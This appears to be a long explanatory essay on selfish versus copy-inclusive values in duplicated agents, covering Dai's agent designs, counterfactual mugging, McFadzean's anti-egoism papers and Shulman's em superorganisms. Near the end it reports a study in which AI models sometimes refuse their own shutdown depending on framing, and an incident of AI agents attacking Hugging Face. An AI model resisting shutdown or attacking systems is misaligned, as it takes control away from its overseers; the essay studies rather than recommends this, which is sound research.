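Dai's next design is an agent whose goal is about the world and never changes. The agent's creator includes in the goal a description detailed enough to pick out one individual. Suppose Nora has always wanted things to go well for the girl born in a certain hospital at a certain minute, and she is that girl. The goal contains no "I", and she would pursue it just the same if she were somebody else. One of Dai's readers asked about an agent that the described person carries in a backpack. That agent could have the same goal as Nora, and nobody would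 call it selfish.

What happens after the fork depends on how the description is worded. If it fits anyone whose memories go back to that birth, it fits both women, and the woman in the red room pushes the blanket through. If it follows Nora's old body, and the machine has used that body for the woman in the red room, she keeps the blanket and the woman in the blue room approves, though she is colder. If it requires a body that nobody has ever taken apart, it fits neither woman, and both wake up with nothing to care about. Nora might dislike some of these outcomes if she were selfish in the ordinary way, but as a fixed-description agent she doesn't disagree with her copies in any of them, because all three have the same goal.

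Dai thinks people can't have started out with this design, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. Some readers thought a person could acquire one. A person's memories and past behaviour already single them out, so a goal could point to "whoever has this history". Another reader cited research that infants first form the idea of a person as a being with a body and a mind, and apply it to both themselves and others. They then learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, depending on how readily they catch other people's feelings.

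### An agent that stops caring about people

The remaining design starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. By the evening before the fork, Nora cares only about people who have seen everything she has, including both her future copies. If the women wake in the dark, each still cares about both. When the lights come on, the woman in the red room sees red walls, stops caring about the woman who sees blue, and keeps the blanket. If both rooms had been red, they would have cared about each other until one of them observed something the other didn't, such as a creaking floorboard.

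The narrowing agent makes the same choices as the perception agent here, but it cares about real warmth and would refuse the drug. Dai suspects that people have one of these two designs, or once had one and have since changed themselves into fixed-description agents.

One reader suggested that the narrowing agent is a fixed-description agent that doesn't yet know whom its description fits. On this reading, Nora's goal is always "what is good for me", and she learns more about who that is from each observation. She wouldn't want to stop the narrowing, because that would commit her to her current guess.

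But the conflict over the blanket remains on this reading. The woman in the red room and her copy in the blue room each conclude that the goal refers to herself, whereas two people who carefully investigate an ordinary question ought to reach the same answer. In the evening, Nora expects each of them to act on her own answer. She thinks there is an even chance that the person her goal refers to will be the one without the blanket, so she still values the blanket at 0.5 if it stays and 1.5 if it moves, and still has reason to bind the woman who will hold it.

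### Counterfactual mugging

In the comments, Dai objects that the perception agent would want to change itself before being copied. In the post itself, he argues that neither the perception agent nor the narrowing agent is reflectively consistent, because both would refuse to pay the predictor in the coin game from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). The predictor, Omega, never lies. It asks for $100 if the coin lands tails, and if the coin lands heads, it pays $10,000 to anyone it predicted would pay on tails.

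Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses you $100 and refusing costs you nothing. The perception agent no longer expects to experience the $10,000, so it refuses. The narrowing agent has seen tails, so it has stopped caring about the person who would have seen heads, and it also refuses. Before the toss, both would have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays.

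Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss. An agent that prepares only for games it has heard of would therefore still refuse. It would need a general way of deciding that leads it to pay even in games it hasn't heard of.

Updateless decision theory is meant to provide this. *Another attempt to explain UDT* argues that your decision affects both the universe where the coin landed heads and the one where it landed tails, and that the two have equal weight, so you gain overall by agreeing to pay. A fixed-description agent that decides this way will pay, because the person it cares about exists in both universes. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing.

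A fixed goal doesn't by itself keep an agent's plans consistent. Suppose Nora wants money only to buy mosquito nets for strangers, and cares only about what actually happens. When the coin lands tails in Nesov's game, paying would mean $100 less for nets, so she refuses, even though she would have wanted to pay before the toss. One reply to Dai's 2023 post on the puzzles of updateless decision theory made the general point that an agent that updates on what it sees can be inconsistent without being selfish. Copying Nora doesn't change her plans, because both women exist and both want nets. Copying is therefore a better test of selfishness than Nesov's game, which also tests how an agent treats things that might have happened.

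It is also unclear how much anyone should prepare for Omega. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying answered that someone who has met Omega and seen no sign of No-mega has little reason to think p is that high.

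Another reader gave a more everyday version of the game. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your door with its last two $100 tickets, one of which is certain to win $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Many people would pay Bob back, though they get nothing for it. But you may want to stay friends with Bob, or want him to do the same again, and neither reason applies to Omega.

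### Does AIXI really refuse?

Some of Dai's readers doubted that AIXI would refuse. One participant defended the claim with a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for heads and one for tails, each with probability one half. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it raises the probability of the tails environment to 1, and in that environment paying only loses money.

The doubter replied that the real AIXI's hypotheses are programs that generate sequences of observations, not descriptions of coins and worlds, and that many programs would generate the observation "tails". To understand Omega's offer, AIXI must have had experience that favoured programs representing the rules of the game correctly, and perhaps it does better by paying in those programs. Nobody in the discussion could say how to explain the game to AIXI without deciding in advance whether it does better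 by paying.

Another reader thought the answer depended on AIXI's utility function. If the function counts only revenue in AIXI's own timeline, AIXI refuses, and if it counts the revenue of all its copies in a multiverse, AIXI pays. One objection was that the quadrillionth digit of pi might take the place of the coin toss. That digit is the same in every universe, so no copy would collect the $10,000, though it would still have been worth committing to pay before learning the digit. Another objection was that AIXI can't represent itself or its copies, because it considers only environments that a computer program could generate, and no program can carry out AIXI's calculations. AIXI's uncomputability also makes it hard to see how Omega could predict what AIXI will do.

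These doubts are about AIXI and don't help perception agents in general. An agent that understands Omega's rules, believes them and cares only about what it will experience from now on has $100 to lose and nothing to gain. The blanket case requires only an agent that expects to wake up in one of two rooms and cares about what it will feel there, so it can arise without a predictor.

### Freezing a goal

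Dai expects a narrowing AI to solve its problem by turning itself into a fixed-description agent, with a permanent copy of whatever it values at that moment. What it ends up with depends on when it does this. If Nora is a narrowing agent, she could freeze her goal at any of these points:

| When she freezes it | Whom the goal counts from then on | What the woman in the red room does with the blanket |
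|---|---|---|
| Before her first observation | Everyone | Gives it to whoever needs it most |
| The evening before the fork | Both women | Pushes it through the hatch |
| After the lights come on | The woman in the red room | Keeps it |

In the evening, Nora has a reason to freeze her goal, because otherwise the blanket will stay where it is worth least. The woman in the red room loses this reason once she sees the walls. If someone then offered to restore her goal from the evening before, she would lose 1 unit by accepting and gain nothing she now cares about. If she freezes her goal at that point, it will be stable, and she will keep refusing the offer for as long as she lives.

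An agent that expects to fork therefore has reason to get rid of its selfishness, while one that has already forked has reason to keep it. The woman in the red room has the same kind of goal Nora had, and it is no more reasonable than it was the night before. But the woman who stood to gain from getting rid of it no longer exists. The goal Nora could have frozen in the evening would have been just as stable. Reflective stability can therefore be a reason for an agent to freeze its goal, but a copy can't use it to determine whether the goal she woke up with is the right one to freeze.

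A frozen agent can also look inconsistent from outside. Suppose Omega's coin has just landed tails, and the agent freezes its goal before answering. It no longer cares about the person who would have seen heads, so it will never pay that $100. But it will pay if Omega plays again tomorrow with a new coin, because it cares about both tomorrow's winner and tomorrow's loser. By its own standard, it has no reason to treat the two coins alike.

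It should still word its goal carefully. If the woman in the red room writes "the woman in the red room" and then moves out, her goal may come to refer to the next tenant. If she writes "the woman who woke here on this date, and whoever continues her life", the goal will still cover her after she moves, and will cover both of her copies if she forks again.

### Rewinding a goal

A machine that judges its goal by that same goal has nothing further to consider, but Dai points out that people also ask whether their goals are good ones. They judge this by something he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he finds mysterious. A person might decide that it was a mistake for her values to change just because of what she saw, and restore her earlier values.

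People sometimes treat a change in their concerns as damage. Suppose a fever left Nora indifferent to her sister, and a doctor offered to restore her affection. By her present values she would gain little from the treatment, but she might well accept it, because the fever gave her no reason to stop caring. The woman in the red room can make a similar point, since she learned nothing from the colour of her walls about how cold the other woman is or how much the blanket would help. A defender of her selfishness would answer that the comparison begs the question, because affection for a sister can survive learning which sister one is, whereas selfish concern is supposed to depend on who one is.

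Deciding where rewinding should stop is also hard, since an agent that goes all the way back is no longer selfish. The fork is a natural place to stop, because both women remember what Nora wanted that evening and could each return to it without consulting the other. A human may have no earlier stopping place. Dai's narrowing agent once cared about everybody, but Dai invented that starting point as a concrete example, and infants probably don't begin life that way. A woman who adopted concern for everyone would therefore be taking on a new goal, not recovering an old one, and would need a moral argument for it.

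A selfish copy may have a more practical reason to rewind if the other woman is deciding the same thing. Suppose there will be ten cold nights. Each night a single blanket arrives in whichever room is warmer, and each room is equally likely to be the warmer one. As before, the blanket is worth 1 unit to the woman who has it and 3 to the other. On average, each woman's total over the ten nights is:

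| | The other rewinds | The other freezes |
|---|---|---|
| She rewinds | 15 | 0 |
| She freezes | 20 | 5 |

If she reasons evidentially and the other woman has probability p of deciding as she does, she expects 15p from rewinding and 20 − 15p from freezing, so rewinding is better when p is above 2/3. She would do well to decide soon, while they still think alike. After both have rewound, each will share the blanket because she wants to, even if they come to reason differently. This gives her no reason to think that her selfishness was a mistake, and the advantage of rewinding disappears if only one room ever gets a blanket.

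Nesov's game has a symmetric version in which the gain from a policy of paying is certain. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who pays on both sides ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who refuses on both sides gets nothing. An agent that cares only about the side it has seen still loses $100 by paying, unless it treats its choice as evidence of what it would have done on the other side.

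Both remedies are hard to undo. A woman who freezes her selfishness will see no reason to rewind it later, even if rewinding would have been right. If she rewinds it instead, she will see no reason to become selfish again. Dai also allows for a woman who does neither and keeps a way of deciding that fails by its own standard. She can still change her mind, but if she forks again before settling the matter, her copies will quarrel over their blankets.

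Dai's 2023 post on updateless decision theory still listed indexical values as an open problem. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory to study how philosophical questions get answered. He has since said that if his future self follows something like updateless decision theory, it will be because that self thinks it is right, not because of an earlier commitment.

One researcher who replied to the 2023 post was less troubled by disagreements between copies. She compared them with hyperbolic discounting and thought that rational agents should settle both by negotiating with themselves. She argued that it is always sensible to commit to caring about one's copies, so an agent that doesn't is irrational. This is good advice for Nora, but the woman in the red room wakes up too late to follow it, and she could only lose the blanket by negotiating over it. Another reader proposed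 that copies should serve the original's interests. This would give them a shared frozen goal, but Nora's machine leaves no original to serve.

### Does "me" still mean anything after a fork?

*I.3 — Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* (McFadzean, 2025), published at the end of that year, makes the stronger claim that egoism is not a coherent goal for an agent that understands it could have copies. McFadzean's objection is that such an agent's word "me" doesn't pick out anything definite for it to value, not that egoism is immoral. The paper comes from Axionic Agency, a small independent project whose papers list two authors, David McFadzean and the language model ChatGPT 5.2.

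Suppose two identical women lie in identical capsules, A₁ and A₂, and only one capsule will open. A selfish woman gives a history of the world a value of 1 if she survives and 0 if she doesn't. The history in which A₁ opens is worth 1 if her picture of the world attaches "I" to A₁ and 0 if it attaches "I" to A₂, though the two pictures agree about every physical event. McFadzean compares this to a law of physics that depended on where a physicist chose to put the origin of a map.

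He states the requirement formally. Let h be a history and π a relabelling, which swaps the names of things in the agent's picture of the world and leaves its predictions as they were. A coherent way of valuing histories, V, must satisfy

V(h) = V(π · h)

for every such π. His theorem concerns two individuals, a and b, who are alike in every respect that one can state without words like "me" or "here", and whose names can be swapped without changing any prediction. An agent that favours a because "me" is attached to a will break the rule, since after the swap it still favours whoever is called a. McFadzean thinks the agent could pick one label arbitrarily or choose between them at random, but that only dropping "me" from its goal would make it more coherent.

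The theorem doesn't apply to the women in the red and blue rooms, because they can be told apart by the colour of their walls, which anyone can state without "me". Suppose the woman in the red room has frozen her goal as "what is good for the woman who woke in the red room". Swapping the women's names doesn't change the value this goal gives to any history, so the goal passes McFadzean's test. The theorem does apply while the women lie in the dark, but then they have no distinguishing description to freeze, and the narrowing agent still cares about both of them.

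McFadzean anticipates attempts to rescue egoism by defining "me" more exactly. In *I.3.1 — Against the Recovery of Egoism* (2025), he replies that an unbroken causal history can branch in two, and which copy counts as the original may depend on how one describes the past. In his view, an agent that spreads its concern over several copies by weight has already given up egoism, so he wouldn't count Nora as an egoist on the evening before the fork. He says a description that fits exactly one person is unstable, because a better picture of the world might reveal a second person who fits it.

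This could happen to the woman in the red room. She might find another red room behind a partition, with a third copy in it who woke on the same date. Her frozen goal would then refer to two women, and she would have to decide whether to add up their welfare or average it. She can fill this gap in her goal, just as people can fill gaps in contracts. The gap doesn't show that the goal meant nothing before she found the partition.

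The objection would also rule out too much. A mother wants her son to flourish, though a machine might copy him, and a curator wants to preserve a particular painting, though there might be an indistinguishable one in another galaxy. If the mere possibility of a duplicate makes a goal incoherent, these goals are incoherent too. But McFadzean accepts goals about particular matters, and the post announcing the papers, *From Parfit to Invariance*, allows that an agent devoted to paperclips may go on caring only about paperclips. It is hard to see why the woman in the red room may not likewise care only about the woman who woke there on a certain date.

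McFadzean's argument therefore changes behaviour less than the project's own summary suggests. *Axionic Agency — Interlude III* (2025) lists the collapse of egoism under reflection among the findings that led the project to drop its earlier name, Axionic Alignment. If McFadzean is right, the woman in the red room has to stop using "me" as the last word in her goal, but she can replace it with a description of herself and keep the blanket. He says that his result doesn't require anyone to care equally about everyone.

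Guillot and O'Brien (2023), in *Self Matters*, argue that the first person is more than a special way of knowing about oneself. A person also has a special relation to herself as the one who acts, and they think this gives her a reason to care about herself that doesn't depend on any further purpose. If they are right, "me" does more than label one of the figures in a picture of the world. A woman who finds the blanket in her hands in the dark, with no idea which room she is in, is still the one who has to decide what to do with it. But Guillot and O'Brien distinguish this self-concern from selfishness, so she could accept everything they say and still push the blanket through the hatch.

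## Copies that accept deletion: Shulman's argument that competition favours shared goals

The woman who keeps the blanket can do so because nobody is competing with her for the room. Shulman considers ems, or copied human minds, who do have competitors and must earn enough to pay for the computers they run on. He calls a group of related ems a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice herself for the group's shared aims. He argues that superorganisms would displace selfish ems.

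A member makes this sacrifice by letting the others delete her, so that another copy can use her computer.

### What a lineage gains from deletion

Suppose Nora is an em who translates letters. In the first hour of a good morning she translates ten. She averages two an hour over a whole day, including sleep and dull afternoons. Her lineage saves a record of her mind from the start of that first hour. Whenever letters arrive, it starts a copy from the record, lets her work for an hour, deletes her, and starts another. The same computer now produces ten letters an hour instead of two.

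These figures are invented, but Shulman expects the method to multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Longer jobs need an extra step. For example, one copy could spend a week learning a client's business, and the lineage could then save a new record of her and start short-lived copies from it.

At the end of her hour, a selfish copy will object to being deleted. She remembers the whole of Nora's life and wants to live through the evening. Suppose her computer can run either her or a fresh copy for the next hour. An hour of life is worth 1 unit to whichever copy gets it, but the tired copy would translate four letters and the fresh one ten. Nora, who gives all her copies equal weight, wants the tired copy deleted because the amount of life is the same either way and she would have six more letters to sell. The tired copy wants to stay because she would otherwise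 lose her hour. The same reversal occurs in Dai's example, but more is at stake here. Nora might side with the tired copy if she thought ten separate hours were worth less than one long day in which a person can finish what she starts.

Saving a mind in its peak state raises output only once. Shulman thinks a lineage would gain more by training copies in rounds, the method Nora could use to test a changed goal, because each round starts from the best copy from the previous one. If each round makes the best copy 10 percent more productive, 17 rounds multiply her output by about five, and 34 rounds by about 25. Some of the training methods will work only on minds very like Nora's, and rivals can't borrow those, so her lineage keeps its lead. But in a round with a thousand trainees, 999 have to accept deletion. If they are selfish and refuse, somebody has to keep paying for their computers.

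Deletion also keeps a lineage's aims from drifting. Members of a superorganism could start from one tested copy and agree to be deleted after a fixed time, before their experiences change what they want. The lineage could then have any number of workers with the same goals, who could cooperate even where no court can help them, for example in guarding a secret.

### Holding back from making more copies

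Ems who share a goal can also refrain from copying themselves too much. Suppose only Nora's lineage knows a certain way of checking contracts. The more copies do this work, the less each earns. With n copies, each earns 10 − n/100 units a day, and its computer costs 1 unit a day. The lineage makes the most profit with 450 copies, who each earn 5.50 units a day and together make 2,025 units a day after costs.

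A copy who cares only about herself and her own successors will fork anyway. The 451st copy earns 5.49 and costs 1, so she makes a profit of 4.49 for the copy who forked her. She also lowers the earnings of the other 450 by a hundredth of a unit each, or 4.50 in all, but the forking copy counts only the hundredth she loses herself. If they all reason like this, they will keep forking until there are 900 of them, each earning 1 unit and making no profit.

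A software company in a similar position relies on patents and copyright. Shulman expects these to work badly for ems, because labour would be such a large part of every business's costs that the temptation to copy illegally would be enormous. A superorganism could limit itself to 450 copies without the law's help and spend the profit on more training. This works only until a rival lineage learns to do the same job, because the rival would then supply the missing copies and take the profit. Limiting its copies also makes a lineage richer but not more numerous, so the limit helps the lineage spread only if it later spends the money on expansion.

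### Losing nine tenths of a population

Shulman's most extreme example is a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death if their side struck first. Shulman writes that for superorganisms the losses would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, because they could rebuild on hardware made with the spoils. A population that doubles every month recovers from a 90 percent loss in less than four months.

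This willingness gives the superorganisms an advantage over a power that lacks it. If both sides have it, neither can rely on fear of death to deter the other, and both are in more danger than before. The example also depends on the copies' shared aims. Copies who want the highest total welfare for their lineage would count every death as a loss, and would strike only if they expected the rebuilt population to make up for it. They would have fewer doubts about striking if they wanted their lineage to rule as much territory as possible.

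### How a small advantage becomes a majority

In an ordinary economy, a worker who is 5 percent less productive than her neighbour earns a little less. Shulman thinks an em in the same position would die. As long as an em earns more than her computer costs, someone can profit by making another copy of her. The new copies push wages down and the price of computers up until each em earns just enough to keep running, and one who earns slightly less can't pay for her computer.

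Suppose there are 1,000 computers for rent. Selfish ems occupy 990 of them, and each earns 1 unit per generation. Ten members of a superorganism occupy the rest and earn 1.05 each. If everybody spends all their income on computers, the rent settles at 1.0005 units. The superorganism can then afford 10.495 computers and the selfish ems 989.505, a loss of about half a computer. But once each side has half the computers, the rent is 1.025 and a selfish em still earns only 1, so one in 41 selfish ems loses her computer each generation.

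Shulman gives no formal model. The example above follows a simple one from population biology, which is not in his paper. Let p be the superorganism's share of all ems at the start, s its advantage in each generation, and pₜ its share after t generations. The ratio between the superorganism and everybody else grows by the factor 1 + s each time:

pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = (1 + s)ᵗ × p/(1 − p)

If the superorganism starts with 1 percent of the population, its ratio to the rest is 1 to 99, and it reaches half when (1 + s)ᵗ = 99. With an advantage s of 5 percent per generation, this takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations.

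| Generation | Superorganism's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 188 | 99% |

With an advantage of 1 percent, a superorganism would take about 462 generations to reach half, and with 20 percent about 25. If it tripled its members' output, as saved peak states might, it would need four or five. Shulman cites economic models in which an em economy could double every few weeks. If a generation lasted one week, the 94 generations would take less than two years.

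Governments might forbid deletion or limit copying. Shulman replies that such rules could be expensive, and that in an economy growing this fast, a country without them could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would then have to drop their own rules or lose their influence.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the advantage stays at 5 percent however large the superorganism becomes. In nature, such an advantage often shrinks. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk about competing AI systems, points out that when one species does very well, the others come under pressure to evolve ways of countering it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and the talk uses it to explain why the oceans contain many kinds of plankton instead of one. Suppose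 the superorganism's advantage falls steadily from 5 percent when it is rare to nothing when it has half the computers. Its share will then approach one half but never pass it.

The calculation also assumes that every new copy keeps the shared goal. Suppose instead that 2 percent of the superorganism's copies turn selfish in each generation and become ordinary ems with ordinary productivity. The superorganism then takes about 206 generations to reach half, and its share levels off at 58 percent, where it loses members as fast as its higher productivity adds them. If 5 percent turn selfish, its share shrinks from the start. A modest advantage therefore does little for a lineage that can't pass on its goal reliably, which is why Shulman's tests and time limits matter so much to his argument.

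A superorganism that begins with a single member may die out before any of this happens. If the number of copies each em leaves varies at random, with an average of 1.05 for the superorganism's members, a lone founder has about a 9 percent chance of starting a lineage that lasts. The calculation avoids this problem by starting from 1 percent of a large population.

The argument also takes copying for granted. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), a study of self-copying computer programs, each program must divide a limited supply of energy among computing, dealing with other programs and reproducing. Ems would face a similar choice, since a superorganism that uses much of its 5 percent to test loyalties has less left for new copies.

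### Hanson's doubts about cost

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file. Sharing values would then be easy, because every part of a large system could store the same file. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

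Hanson objects more specifically that short-lived copies of a single em would learn too little. Suppose a lineage has to keep accounts, translate letters and repair machines. One all-round em could do 7 units of any of these in a day. If three copies each spent years on a different job, each could do 10 units a day of that job. The specialists produce 43 percent more, far more than a 5 percent gain from better cooperation. But they have changed in different ways, and he sees no easy way to merge them into one mind that has learned everything.

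Shulman's lineage could keep a saved record of each specialist and start short-lived copies from all three. This preserves the skills, but the accountant and the mechanic now come from different records, and each has had years in which her goals could change, so the lineage would have to test them separately. The effort needed to share a goal therefore grows more with the number of different jobs a lineage does than with the number of copies doing each one.

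AI systems may have an easier way around this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that an AI system's memory can be copied along with its program. One future it describes is a "super-collective" of a great many similar agents that continuously share what they know and cooperate very closely. If an accountant could send her skill to a mechanic, neither would have to live a separate life to acquire it. Hanson's question about the small file applies here too, because the mechanic might take in some of the accountant's changed values along with the skill.

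Hanson also thinks that making minds even more loyal would probably weaken them in some other way, such as by reducing their mental agility. Genetic and cultural evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into strongly loyal teams, so he concludes that people are already well adapted to teamwork. This argument is weaker for deletion than for teamwork in general. People did not evolve in conditions where a copy could replace them the next morning, so there may be easy improvements that evolution has not made.

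### Hanson's doubts about scale

Even if shared goals are an advantage, they may be one only in fairly small groups. Hanson observes that values are more integrated within one brain than within a family or a species, and within a team or firm than within a nation. If sharing values were as easy and useful as Shulman thinks, one might expect to see much more of it on large scales. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that em organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones, not that one or a few of them would grow to run the whole world.

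Part of his reason is that people can want the same thing and still coordinate badly. Two copies who want to save a burning house may both run for the same bucket, while strangers with different goals coordinate well every day by using prices. A shared goal removes the temptation to cheat, but people still need information to coordinate.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* attributes much of the limit on the size of human organisations to cheating, though how much cheating matters is disputed. A pharaoh can't conquer the world in person. He has to send a general, who may decide to become pharaoh himself, and appoint officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, which the speaker expects would allow much larger organisations than any in human history. An em could do much the same.

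The speaker also names two limits to the argument. A copy sent to a distant star can exchange only a few messages with the rest of its lineage and may come to want something else. Even without such distance, some members may begin to reproduce for their own sake, which the speaker calls "mind cancer". If one copy in 10,000 turns selfish each week, a lineage of 1,000 produces about one rebel every ten weeks, but a lineage of a million produces 100 every week. A rebel who goes unnoticed and doubles her numbers weekly will have about a million descendants after 20 weeks. A large lineage therefore needs to catch almost every rebel quickly.

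Hanson later added a concession to his post. He expects em labour markets to have a natural scale of training, at which copies of one intensively trained em do all the work in some range of jobs. These copies would agree on values more easily and so coordinate "a bit better". He and Shulman therefore agree that lineages with partly shared goals would be common. They disagree about how much a lineage would gain by sharing goals more fully, and neither offers a measurement that would settle the question.

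### The behaviour and the goal behind it

Even if Shulman is right that competition would fill the world with ems who accept deletion, this doesn't tell us what those ems would want. Shulman defines a superorganism by what its members are willing to do, and says that "the specific basis of this willingness is not essential." An em might accept deletion because she believes that a copy made last night carries on her life, so she loses no more than someone who can't remember a late party. She might be willing to die a hundred million times, as a soldier is willing to die for her country, as long as other copies took up her projects. Or she might want the most good in the world and think that her replacement would do more of it.

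These ems behave alike when a lineage replaces one of them with a copy made the night before, but differently in other cases. The table compares them in cases where the replacement would do more with the computer than the em it replaces, and nobody else would be worse off.

| What she cares about | Gives way to a copy made last night | Gives way to a copy-sibling who split off years ago | Gives way to a stranger |
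|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever carries on her own recent life | yes | no | no |
| Her lineage | yes | yes | no |
| Everyone | yes | yes | yes |
| Herself, but a court enforces a contract for replacing her with copies | yes | yes | no |

If only the sacrifices in the second column ever come up, competition doesn't favour any of these ems over the others, because they all have the same advantage over ems who refuse. Competition starts to favour a copy-inclusive goal only when lineages often need a member to make way for a distant relative, or when members often have the chance to give their computers to strangers. The em who cares about everyone could still do well if she looked further ahead and kept her computer for now, so that there would be more ems like her to help people later. Until then, she would be hard to tell from a loyal member of her lineage.

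A reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias also argued that sharing a value isn't enough. If all the ems in a lineage believe that the individual comes first, they gain nothing from agreeing. The reader thought members could differ about almost anything as long as each ranked the superorganism's needs, as announced by its leaders, above her own life. Such an em is obedient but needn't care about her copies' welfare, so her goal isn't copy-inclusive in the way Nora's would be. She might obey an order that made all of them miserable.

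Surveys of philosophers suggest that the belief about survival would be neither rare nor universal. Shulman relied on a 2009 survey about teleportation. In the 2020 survey, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 35 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation, and 40 percent thought that the person dies. Another question, about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, is closer to the situation of Shulman's ems. On that question, only 27 percent favoured survival and 54 percent favoured death. Neither question mentions deletion, and holding an opinion about a thought experiment is very different from consenting to die. But selection doesn't need a majority, because a few willing ems are enough to start a lineage.

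### Similar sacrifices from different motives

Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, the abstract of a seminar in Oxford, applies the argument to any intelligent software that is cheap to copy, not only to copied brains. Such software now exists, and some researchers have begun to ask why it cooperates. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed three AI models in a fictional economy where each running instance pays 10 credits a round for its computing and shuts down for good if its balance falls below zero. Each model chose between packages of work for itself and for another instance. Some packages would leave the model unable to pay but give the other instance 10,000 extra credits.

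OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork". The two descriptions were otherwise identical, and both said that the other instance shared the model's whole memory up to that point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 accepted shutdown for nearly every kind of partner, including models with a different history and different weights (the numbers set by training).

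Perrault and Wilder then tested whether each model valued the other instance's success for its own sake or expected something in return. They told the models that future partners would see their choices. Sol became more generous with credits and pleasant tasks, as one would expect from an agent that cares about its reputation, but no more willing to shut down. Fable hardly changed. In another version, they told the models that the test would run many times and that a model's score was its average credits. Sol and a third model, GLM 5.3, became less cooperative. Fable began to value credits for its own copies above credits for others, and became more willing to let a copy shut down for the sake of the total, which is close to how a member of a superorganism would act.

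These results support the distinction between behaviour and goal. A model that gives way to anybody and a model that gives way only to its "continuation" both look self-sacrificing in one test, but would behave differently in another. The experiment is weaker evidence of what AI systems want, because the credits were imaginary, no instance's survival really depended on them, and Perrault and Wilder stress that a different framing can change the models' choices dramatically. It also involved no competition between lineages, so it can't show whether selection would favour one motive over another.

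The same uncertainty arises outside the laboratory. Perrault and Wilder discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some seemed to give up their own chances of success to help the group. They argue that the public evidence doesn't settle whether those agents cared about the group or had other reasons to cooperate. The motive matters for predicting behaviour, because an agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy whose interests oppose its own, while an agent that helps only because the copy shares its goals should stop.

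### Selection without anyone choosing

To change her copies' goals, Nora had to care about both women, foresee their quarrel, and own a machine that could rewrite a mind. Selection requires none of this, only that lineages differ in how their members treat one another, that copies inherit the difference, and that there are too few computers for everybody. The founder of a successful lineage might never have thought about the problem. She might be loyal by temperament, or believe that a copy made last night will carry on her life after she is deleted. Even if that belief is false, it will spread just as fast, because the lineage gains computers through its members' willingness to be deleted. The success of such ems would therefore not be evidence that they are right about survival, or that the selfish ems they replaced were irrational.

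Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a case in which deliberate choice and selection would work together. They propose a company that humans own and AI systems run. Whoever holds the company's digital key can spend its money, including the money that pays for the AIs' computing. An AI that holds the key has to decide whether to share it with copies of itself. It can share the key safely if it wants all its copies, together, to help their users and treat animals better. But if it wants to be the one who helps, each copy will want that for itself and will try to take the company's resources from the others.

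A careful AI would therefore share full control only with agents whose goals match its own. But AIs may misjudge each other, or themselves. If two rivals hold the key to a company, each has reason to spend the money before the other does, and the company soon can't pay for their computing. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be those whose controlling AIs agree, whether or not the AIs reached agreement by reasoning. They also expect selection to favour AIs that use "I" to mean the company. Such an AI can say "I want to make users happy" and lose nothing if another instance replaces it.

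This shared goal covers a different group from Nora's. It would include an unrelated AI that works for the same company and leave out a copy that works for a competitor. Selection favours loyalty to any group that shares its resources, and a lineage is only one such group. The argument also allows for selfish workers. A company can give them narrow permissions and a share of its resources in return for their work, which is much like Hanson's answer to Shulman. Shared goals matter most for the few agents who could ruin the company.

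Selection also gives a selfish copy no reason to change. Suppose the tired translator learns that selfish lineages like hers will be almost extinct in 188 generations. If she accepts deletion to prevent this, she dies today. Before the fork, Nora may have a reason to change, but only to the extent that she cares about descendants that distant.

Selection may also favour outcomes that Nora would not have chosen for her copies. She wants their lives to go well, but selection depends only on how many computers they hold. Suppose a superorganism with a 5 percent advantage lets its members spend 4 percent of their income on enjoyment, while its rivals spend everything on computers. Its advantage falls to 0.8 percent, and it takes about 577 generations to reach half the population instead of 94. If its members spend 5 percent, it dies out. Shulman fears a worse outcome, in which lineages on the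 edge of subsistence have to adopt alterations that raise output even if they risk insanity or a change of values. In time this might produce a population that earlier humans and ems would think worthless.

Shulman suggests that superorganisms might end the competition themselves. Two that distrust each other could make a treaty and enforce it with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. Any inspector could raise the alarm alone, and both sides could regularly restore the inspectors to their saved states, so that nobody could win them over and they couldn't carry secrets home. But the treaty might come late, after competition had changed what the lineages want. He therefore recommends taking great care over the character of the first ems, since the lineages that eventually negotiate would descend from them.

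## Clones in nature: soldier aphids and other animals that die for their copies

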